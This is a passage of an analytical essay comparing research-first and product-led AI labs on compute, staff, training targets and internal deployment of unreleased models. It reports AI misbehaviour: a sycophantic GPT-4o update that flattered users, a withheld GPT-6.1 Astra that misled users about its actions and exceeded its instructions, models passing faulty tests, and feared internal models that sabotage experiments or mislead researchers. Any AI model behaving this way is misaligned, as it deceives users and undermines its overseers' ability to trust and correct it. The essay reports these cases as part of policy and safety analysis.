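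Anthropic more clearly chose to hold back computing power it could have sold. Its prospectus says that customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing power available, yet the company kept at least 66 percent of that power for training, research and internal use. This is close to what a research-first laboratory would do, although Anthropic also took in $16.3 billion in half a year and presumably expects its research to produce better products.

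Anthropic also avoids part of the conflict by renting extra computing power for short periods, at a higher price, when demand exceeds its capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that short-term commitments of $5 billion were a main reason for the company's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Customer demand increased Anthropic's spending, but it didn't necessarily take chips from research. The formula overstates how much computing power customers take from research when a company can rent chips for them that it wouldn't have rented otherwise.

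SpaceX made the opposite choice. It has its own AI laboratory, SpaceXAI, which trains the Grok models, but it rents part of its data centres to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI used the equivalent of about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, the fewest of the five laboratories it tracks. SpaceX's chips might do more for AI research at a stronger laboratory, and the rent Anthropic pays suggests that it thinks so, but renting them out does little to help SpaceXAI catch up.

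At Meta and Google, the frontier laboratory competes for chips with the rest of the company. Epoch AI's central estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs is about one million H100 equivalents, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 million because outsiders can't see how Meta divides its chips between the laboratory and other AI uses. Such a laboratory could gain far more than the formula gives if its parent company decided that AI research mattered most, because the company could hand over chips that had never served the laboratory's own customers. The laboratory's leaders would first have to prevail over the people who run the businesses that pay for the chips.

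### Staff

The number of employees who serve customers is much harder to estimate. OpenAI grew from about 3,000 employees in mid-2025 to 4,000 at the end of the year. As their best guess, Sevilla and colleagues assume that 40 percent of its staff costs went on running its products, only because about 40 percent of its computing did.

If the guess is right, moving all of these people to research would increase the research staff by two-thirds. With labour's influence at one-third, as in the model that Ho and Whitfill consider, this would speed up research by 19 percent. Moving 40 percent of the chips as well would raise the total speedup to 67 percent. But salespeople and company lawyers couldn't immediately start designing training runs. The engineers who keep the service running could move most easily, since they already know how to get the most out of large numbers of chips.

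The company could instead stop employing salespeople and hire researchers with the money. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives OpenAI's audited costs for 2024 as $1.11 billion for sales and marketing and $7.81 billion for research and development. Moving all the sales and marketing money to research would have increased the research budget by 14 percent. The potential saving has probably grown since. A March 2026 analysis of frontier companies' job postings, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles (sales and related work). Anthropic's sales and marketing costs rose 16-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its research costs rose fivefold, though much of the sales and marketing money went to cloud companies that resell Claude.

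### Agents as the next large user

Even a research-first laboratory wouldn't have all of its chips for experiments, because its staff need many of them to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI hasn't published the share of its chips that these agents use. Suppose the share was 5 percent, and the agents' use of chips doubled monthly while the company's total tripled or quadrupled in a year. After about three months, the agents would use as large a share of OpenAI's chips as paying customers use of Anthropic's.

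Growth at that rate can't last long, and a sensible laboratory would stop adding agents once another experiment was worth more than another agent. But every chip that runs an agent is unavailable for the experiments the agent proposes. If a laboratory stopped serving customers, its own researchers' demand for chips could replace customer demand within a year.

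## Training for users' approval and training for research

A lab that keeps its customers can still choose what to teach its models. The case for a research-first lab assumes that teaching a model to please users takes effort away from teaching it research skills, or even makes it worse at research. Either effect would slow the lab down.

### How ratings become a training signal

Preference training usually begins after a model has learned to imitate good answers from people or from other models. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Asking people about every answer would be far too slow, so the company uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Developers commonly assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

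chance of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

The main model then answers thousands of requests. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the reward model only approximates people's tastes, the main model can start giving odd answers that score well but nobody would like. Developers can limit this by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour.

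No step in this process checks whether an answer is right. If raters prefer correct answers, the reward model will learn to favour them, but it will also learn the raters' other preferences. People may prefer an answer because it matches their views, sounds friendly or is long enough to look thorough. Much depends on who does the rating, because a specialist with an hour to check a proof gives a very different signal from a user who quickly taps thumbs up or down.

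### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

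Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have 0.3 times the weight of the main signal, the frank answer scores 0.05 higher overall. If they have half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, and training starts to reinforce flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began restoring the old version the following Monday.

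The episode is good evidence that training for users' approval can make a model's answers worse, but weak evidence that it makes the model less capable, because the automated tests that looked good included maths and coding. OpenAI also lost little time to the episode. Tuning a chatbot takes regular work even without such a failure. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and each needed new post-training and testing.

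### Warm models and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when trained to be warmer. In a controlled experiment, they took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers.

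All five models made more mistakes afterwards. On average, their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Across the four tests, warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7.4 points. When users added a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points. When users said they were sad, the gap was nearly 12 points.

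To check whether warmth was responsible, rather than extra training of any kind, the team also trained three of the models on curt, neutral versions of the same answers. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower.

This weakness would matter in a laboratory. If a researcher blames a failed run on the wrong piece of code, a model that agrees too readily could send them off on a day of useless debugging. But the warm models scored about as well as before on a broad knowledge exam and on school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge exam.

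The experiment also used no reward model or ratings. It tested the effect of copying a warm style, whereas a company can reward warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying this, but they don't know whether it would preserve both.

### Tuning for a public ranking

Companies have sought approval from voters on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, as well as from their own users. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with essentially the same formula that reward models use. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

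This kind of selection can raise a company's ranking without improving its models. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

They also tested what a company gains by training on conversations from the site. They trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters for the same number of steps, taking 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training data from the site. On questions typical of the site, with GPT-4o standing in for human voters, the three versions beat a rival model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. The site's data did not improve the model's general knowledge, as the three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent on the same kind of knowledge exam that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

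The other half of this result is less often noticed. At 70 percent, the conversations had displaced most of a training mix that included maths and code, yet the model lost only 0.6 points on the exam. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, so such an exam might miss a loss of coding skill. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that chasing votes ruins a model. (Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the site and, as they disclose, had found its own models shown less often than its rivals'.)

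### What happens to the next model

None of these results shows that a laboratory with a popular chatbot develops its next model more slowly. Post-training changes a copy of the pretrained network, so the laboratory keeps the original and can train one copy to chat and another to do research, much as OpenAI has offered Codex models for programming alongside its general ones. It also doesn't have to start its next pretraining run from the chatbot.

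The tuning itself can also take little compute. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each of their four open models on a server with two or three chips. A large company's post-training is far more elaborate and probably mainly requires staff time and chips for reinforcement learning, both of which the company could have used to train research skills instead.

Flattery could still affect the next model indirectly. Researchers may use the chat version in their daily work and suffer from its faults, and a company that generates training data with its existing models may reproduce their habits in the new one. A laboratory can fix both problems and keep its chatbot by using a separate model for research and filtering its training data.

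### When a program judges the answer

Training on checkable tasks uses a program, rather than people's opinions, to score the model's answers. In the simplest case, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A common method has the model try each problem several times and strengthens whatever led to better-than-average attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the model learns from the difference between those two and the other six. If all eight fail, it learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

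Flattery can't raise a reward that comes from tests, but the tests can be wrong. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) explains that this is a bigger problem in programming than in maths, because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting or an untested special case. A model trained on such tests learns to pass them, which is not quite the same as learning to write good code.

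AI research questions rarely have known answers, but many experiments produce measurable results, and developers can build training environments around those. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) defines a research task as a problem description, a dataset, starter code and a scoring procedure. The agent reads and edits the code, runs commands and submits solutions over a limited number of rounds. People have written too few such tasks to train an agent, so a stronger model generates them from public datasets. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) adds a fixed budget of time or computing power and hides the scoring program from the agent. The environment runs each program the agent submits and uses its score as the reward.

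Some of these tasks are close to what researchers do at an AI company. In one from *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents rewrite the code that trains a small language model. They have ten minutes on eight H100 chips, the result has to fit into 16 megabytes, and the score depends on how well it predicts unseen text. In another, they try to train an image classifier to 96 percent accuracy as quickly as possible.

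An accuracy score between 0 and 1 can serve directly as a reward, but some measures of error have no upper limit. For those, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the position that the agent's solution would have reached on a competition leaderboard.

### The price of practising research

Research practice takes far more computing power than maths practice, because every attempt includes an experiment. Each attempt at the ten-minute task on eight chips uses 80 chip-minutes. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient* uses a batch of 128 attempts for each update to the model. At that batch size, a single update on this task would take about 170 chip-hours.

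More realistic tasks take longer. AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks based on published machine-learning papers, gives an agent 24 hours on one H200 chip, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). It is a test rather than a training environment, but training at that scale would use more than 3,000 chip-hours per update. By contrast, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model on maths problems in about three hours on eight chips, which is about as many chip-hours as one attempt at an AIRS-Bench task.

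Developers therefore have a strong incentive to keep the experiments short. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient* limits most of its tasks to ten minutes on two ordinary processors. An agent can learn a lot about coding and debugging from such tasks, but it mostly learns which ideas improve results within ten minutes. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run, so an agent trained only on tiny experiments might learn to discard a new idea whose advantage also grows with scale.

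A research-first laboratory could use its extra chips for longer practice tasks. Its choice of training target may matter most here, because a product-led laboratory has little commercial reason to pay for such tasks. But even a research-first laboratory couldn't run thousands of month-long experiments to give its models practice. To train their judgement about experiments that long, it would probably have to use the opinions of its best researchers, which is still preference training, with researchers instead of users as the raters.

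### How much the training target matters

Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained copies of a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved maths problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered ordinary chat requests and was never given correct answers; a reward model scored its replies. The table also includes a copy trained half on maths with the checker and half on chat with the reward model.

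| Test | Before training | Maths only | Chat only | Half maths, half chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 81.0 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 76.3 |

On the easier maths test, chat training produced 93 percent of the gain that maths training did. It produced 61 percent of the gain on AIME and nearly all of it on one of the programming tests. On OlympiadBench, a third competition test, the chat-trained copy did slightly better than the maths-trained one, so the advantage of maths training did not consistently grow with difficulty. The maths-trained copy fell much further behind in conversation than the chat-trained copy did in maths. The mixed copy beat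 both specialists on MATH500 and did almost as well as the better one on every other test.

If frontier training worked like this, a product-led laboratory would lose very little research ability by pleasing its customers, while a laboratory that ignored conversation would have a much less attractive product. A company that did both would get most of the benefits of each.

There are good reasons not to extend the result that far. The models were tiny, and most of the maths gains came within the first 1,000 prompts, so replacing half of the 5,000 could do little harm. Almost any decent training seems to have brought out abilities that the models already had from pretraining. Frontier laboratories train for much longer, at a scale where extra practice on hard problems may keep improving the model, in which case time spent on chat would be lost. The reward model was also trained on a large set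 of careful preferences and may have recognised good reasoning, which makes it a better training signal than thumbs-up ratings would be.

### Whether specialists stay good at other things

A research-first laboratory also needs to know how training a model in some fields affects its performance in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields the training had covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One small coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 in others.

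Because these models differed in many ways, the team also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on maths helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with medical, legal or financial questions. Training on those less structured subjects also helped with maths and code, but didn't reliably help with other less structured subjects. Yin and colleagues got a similar result a year later with chat and maths, where training on the less structured work also helped with structured problems more than the reverse.

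In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning only on maths. Its score on a set of hard maths problems rose from 13 to 55.7 percent, and on programming problems from 29.7 to 40.6 percent. It also got slightly better at medical questions and did not get worse at following instructions.

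The models' starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a purely pretrained model that answered only 10 percent of one set of conversational questions correctly, so almost any training that taught it to give proper answers would have raised its scores. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded such models and used ones that could already answer questions, whose scores therefore had more room to fall.

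The training method also mattered. When Huan and colleagues used the same maths problems but trained the model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2 to 42.3 percent. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which seems to change it less. A laboratory that wants to specialise a model without ruining its general abilities should therefore pay as much attention to the training method as to the training data.

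Training a model in one skill does not always improve a closely related one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* describes training small models to choose the best of several candidate solutions, a very modest form of judgement. Practice at judging maths solutions improved the models' judgement of code, but practice with code did little for their judgement of maths. No study of this kind has tested whether practice with maths or code improves judgement about which experiments to run, the skill a research-first laboratory most needs.

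### One general ability or many separate ones

If all skills improved together, the training target would hardly matter. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses models' results on many benchmarks to examine how closely skills move together. The weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models accounts for about half of it, and every benchmark has a positive weight in that combination. Models that do well on graduate-level science questions also tend to do well at programming and maths.

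Epoch AI warns elsewhere that comparing models from different years makes such correlations look stronger, because newer models are better than much older ones at nearly everything. The general factor may therefore partly reflect when each model was released.

A weaker second factor, only borderline significant, separates models that are good at acting on a computer from those that are good at vision and very hard maths. It gives high weight to office work in a simulated company, operating ordinary software and building factories in a computer game. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, hence the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI did this analysis around the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, so it is weak evidence of how today's models compare.

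Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. The Claude factor is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, although they might buy those tasks even if skills transferred well.

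Neither world fully supports the research-first claim. In a deep world, an AI that was superhuman at research would probably be superhuman at most other mental work, but a laboratory would gain little by aiming at research, since a chatbot company's models would improve at research too. In a contingent world, aiming at research would help, but the resulting AI might be no better than its rivals at anything else. A laboratory would get both a faster route and general superhuman ability only in a world somewhere in between, or if its AI researcher discovered a much more general way of learning.

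Money also matters more in a contingent world. If every improvement in every field needs its own training data and computing power, a laboratory could finance a superb AI researcher from its savings or investors' money and then be unable to afford to teach it law, medicine and management.

### Coding, and what customers don't buy

The conflict between serving customers and doing research is mildest at companies that sell to programmers, because a good coding agent is useful for both. Developers also notice when code doesn't work, so they are harder to win over with flattery than someone chatting about the news.

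Anthropic is the clearest example. Epoch AI says the company has focused on agentic coding and thinks Claude's unusual profile is probably deliberate. Anthropic also has the best evidence of any laboratory that AI is speeding up its research, although METR's findings can't establish that the coding focus is the reason. The market for coding agents may have brought the company's training targets close to those of a research-first laboratory while earning it billions of dollars.

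Customers also pay for some machine-learning skills. Many of the tasks in *Frontis-MA1* come from Kaggle, a website where companies and others post data problems as competitions, and businesses employ data scientists to solve similar problems. An agent that can clean a dataset and fit a good predictive model has many potential buyers outside the AI industry.

Fewer customers would pay for an agent that can manage a programme of experiments. A bank, for example, would normally buy a finished model. *RSIGym* (2026) is the closest thing to practice for managing such a programme. An agent receives a budget for improving a model and has to divide it among generating data, training candidates and evaluating them. It can check its balance at any time, but if the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. The agent has to save enough for evaluation to find out which candidate is best,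 but the more it spends on testing each one, the fewer it can train.

Predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold in a much larger run is just as specialised, and so is building the environments in which other models practise. OpenAI's agents usually fail to build these environments without help. A lack of customer demand doesn't fully explain weak research skills, because the same agents did best at monitoring training runs, which hardly any customer needs either.

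A product-led laboratory can also train models in these skills for its own use. OpenAI is pursuing an automated researcher while running the world's most popular chatbot. Laboratories then differ in how much expensive practice they are willing to pay for. A laboratory can recover the cost of coding practice through sales, but it has to recover the cost of an agent's practice at spending research budgets through better models.

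## Keeping the newest models inside the company

A laboratory that has paid to develop a model's research skills recoups its investment sooner if its researchers start using the model immediately. They can usually start well before customers do, because internal deployment (using a model inside the company that built it) skips most of the work of a release. How much this speeds up their research depends on how early they start and how much better the new model is than their current one.

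### What a company can skip

Before releasing a model publicly, a company has to test how strangers might misuse it, train it to refuse dangerous requests, build it into apps and find enough chips to serve its users. Internal use requires less of this work because employees are a much smaller group and the company knows who they are. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. And since no customer depends on a particular version, the company can keep retraining the model instead of saving up changes for the next release.

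According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to make sure it wouldn't damage internal systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. Selected partners got the model six weeks later, on 7 April, when Anthropic also published about 245 pages of test results and other documentation. Anthropic presumably spent some of those six weeks finishing the model, so release testing doesn't explain the whole gap.

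A model for internal use can also be slow. Chat users expect an answer within seconds, and TechRadar's *OpenAI har nettopp lansert GPT-6.2* (2026) reports that OpenAI subscribers who pay $200 a month now get an "Ultrafast" mode, up to eight times as fast as GPT-6 Astra in standard mode. A researcher can leave a slow model working overnight. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One of its developers said in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) that it thought for hours, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 thought for seconds.

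### When a model is too expensive to sell

A laboratory can weigh the cost of running a model against the cost of its whole research programme, whereas customers weigh the price of an answer against what it is worth to them. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research, or about $27 million a day, and a new model makes that research 5 percent more productive. The gain is worth about $1.4 million a day, so the laboratory can justify spending up to that much on running the model, even if hardly anyone would buy it at that cost. If chips are scarce, the laboratory also has to consider what the same chips could have earned from customers or contributed to other experiments.

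OpenAI's work in mathematics gives an idea of how much a company will spend on one problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had settled a 90-year-old question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a summary of a newsletter, puts the effort at about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. That would be 880,000 agent-hours, so even a bill of $5 million would come to less than $6 an hour for each agent. This is far below a mathematician's pay, but very few customers would buy a single answer for $5 million. (The prize for this one is $1 million.)

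The Indian Express article *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes an OpenAI model, then available only inside the company, that tried to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight chips. It came up with a new schedule for reducing the learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes to a network), which cut the training time significantly. But the test was tiny, and a schedule that works on a small network may not help a large one.

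Price matters inside a laboratory too, especially when researchers run many agents at once. According to InfoCity, OpenAI's employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their standard model, although GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger. On one programming benchmark, Sol scores less than half a percent lower than Astra at about a fifth of the cost. An extremely expensive model is therefore most useful for the few problems that cheaper ones can't solve, and most daily work goes to a model that customers can also buy.

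### What a two-month head start is worth

Suppose each new model makes research staff 20 percent faster, and developing the next one would take six months at their old pace. If staff can use the new model from the first day, they finish in 6 ÷ 1.2, or five months. If they have to wait two months for the public release, they do two months of work at the old pace and the remaining four months' worth in 4 ÷ 1.2, or 3.3 months, for a total of 5.3 months. Starting two months earlier therefore saves about ten days.

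If research at the old pace has a speed of 1, the saving in each round is:

months of earlier use × (1 − 1 ÷ speed with the new model)

| Gain from the new model | Round if staff start at once | Round if staff wait two months | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 months | 5.3 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 4.0 months | 4.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 100% | 3.0 months | 4.0 months | 1.0 month |

With a 20 percent gain, six rounds take 30 months with early access and 32 months without it. The time saved per round grows only if later models bring larger gains. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that all the company's use of AI together makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast, so a 20 percent gain from one model would already be quite large.

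The example assumes that the early version is as good as the released one and that staff can make full use of it from the first day. Both assumptions make the saving look larger than it would be. The example also assumes that preparing a release takes none of the researchers' time, which makes it look smaller. If they spent two weeks of every round on release work, skipping that work would save more time than the early start.

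But a product-led laboratory can also let its researchers use a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its partners did, and OpenAI was testing Astra on open mathematical problems at least a month before customers got it. A research-first laboratory has an advantage over such companies only if it spends less effort on releases or keeps its models away from researchers at rival laboratories.

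Keeping a model from rivals could still give a laboratory an advantage. The Rundown AI argues that laboratories can use new models heavily before outside researchers get them, and that the advantage could compound if this early use improves later models and methods. Researchers who have already learned how to assign work to a model may also keep some of their lead after its release. The newsletter adds that nobody has measured how large the effect is.

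Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend. Anthropic had used those earlier models heavily in its research, but it attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI speeding up its work. It concluded that AI was not yet compressing two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than it had for any earlier model.

### Models that the public couldn't use

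Companies have lately used new models internally for weeks or a few months before releasing them. The dates below are the earliest known for internal use, and staff may have started sooner.

| Model | In use inside the company | First outside access | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | None planned for several months | Research project, not a product |
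| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April, selected partners only | Hacking ability |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September, selected organisations first | Extra safeguards |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Early September 2026 | None by early October | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Release cancelled | Deception and exceeding instructions |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. The company gave it to organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity. Anthropic's written safety policy did not require this restriction. By June the company was releasing a newer model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). In the later 5.2 versions, Fable has stronger safeguards and is on general sale, while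 only verified organisations can get Mythos. If safeguards can make a powerful model safe enough to sell, a company has less reason to keep it entirely in-house.

OpenAI's Astra follows a similar pattern. On 1 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of the model had produced results on ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. A month later, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, OpenAI officials described Astra as significantly more capable than the company's best public model. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a much better model than its customers did for at least a month.

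Astra's release closed that gap only briefly. According to ClawBeat, Astra had been on the market for less than a week when OpenAI called the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof "significantly more capable." In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by this unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the claims. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

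OpenAI probably didn't hold this model back because of cost, since most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, which it already sells. The model may have been unfinished. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. If it was unfinished, this shows that researchers inside a company can start using a model before its training is over.

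GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a model withheld for safety. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in tests the model misled users about its actions more than its predecessor had, and was too willing to go beyond its instructions. *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) cites an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. The report also mentions internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

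None of these is a clear case of a laboratory withholding a finished model to get ahead of its rivals. The olympiad model comes closest, but it was an experiment by a small team, and one OpenAI researcher thought a release by the end of the year was possible. A company could also withhold a model both for safety and to get ahead but mention only safety, as the fictional OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The motive matters less to the speed of research than one might expect, because staff can keep using a model that is too dangerous to sell. But OpenAI has restricted its own researchers' use of some models after incidents, so internal access isn't guaranteed.

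### Why laboratories release their models anyway

A secret model gives its owner an advantage only until rivals have one as good. The AI Futures Project estimates that the top American companies are at most two months apart, which is about as long as the head start in the example. Once one of these companies releases an equally good model, everyone can use it, including researchers at the other laboratories.

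The three big American laboratories released flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and two GPT-6.2 models from OpenAI on 17 November. Anthropic cut the price of its flagship by a fifth, and eight days later OpenAI charged the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. A laboratory that kept its newest model internal that month would have done so while customers were looking at its competitors' new models.

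Companies can also sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for themselves. The day after news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. This resembles OpenBrain's release of Agent-3-mini, except that OpenAI had wanted to sell the larger model too. OpenAI launched new language models on at least five dates between early September and mid-November, so its customers were rarely far behind the company itself.

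Skilled people with public models can sometimes keep up with an unreleased one. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, relying heavily on Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they had a breakthrough on 15 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI started its internal model on the problem. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and its agents finished within four days.

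It is unclear how independent the two efforts were. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer about training. The internal model was impressively fast either way, but the episode is a poor measure of how far ahead of public models it was. It also shows a drawback of releasing a good model, since one of the people using OpenAI's tools worked for its closest competitor.

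### What outsiders can see

People who follow AI through public releases always see somewhat old models. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the governance of advanced systems inside AI companies a "critical blind spot", because companies will use the most advanced systems internally first. As a laboratory relies more on these systems for research, outsiders can tell less from its products about how fast it is progressing.

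The usual approach to safety testing adds to the risk of keeping models inside the company. Companies have concentrated on tests before public release, as manufacturers do with cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is inadequate for AI, which can do harm while it is still inside the company. One fear is that an internal model could affect its successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model might quietly sabotage experiments or mislead researchers. This would also slow down a research-first laboratory, which would rely on such models more than any other company.

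California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers some internal use. Kwon and Casper explain that large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, and review these assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the law doesn't define "extensively", and officials get summaries without the underlying test data or an independent way to check them.

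New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules, with a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state, so officials know which companies to watch, though not which models those companies have. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. In both states, a company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to someone else.

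It isn't settled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because the act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and its exemption for scientific research shouldn't extend to developing commercial models. When a company puts a model on the market, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a detailed report on it, including how the company has used it to develop other models. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mostly receive a general description of safety procedures.

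Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies disclose much more specific information. Companies would report how long their internal models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the computing for internal AI use goes to internal models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if a company revealed it had moved a lot of computing power to internal use, its rivals might feel they had to move theirs too. In such cases, they suggest that companies publish only rough summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

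In its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI itself argued that AI companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. This would go further than the American state laws. A company can meet California's quarterly reporting duty by sending officials a confidential summary of catastrophic risks, without telling the public how fast its research is going.

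## What customers supply: money and experience

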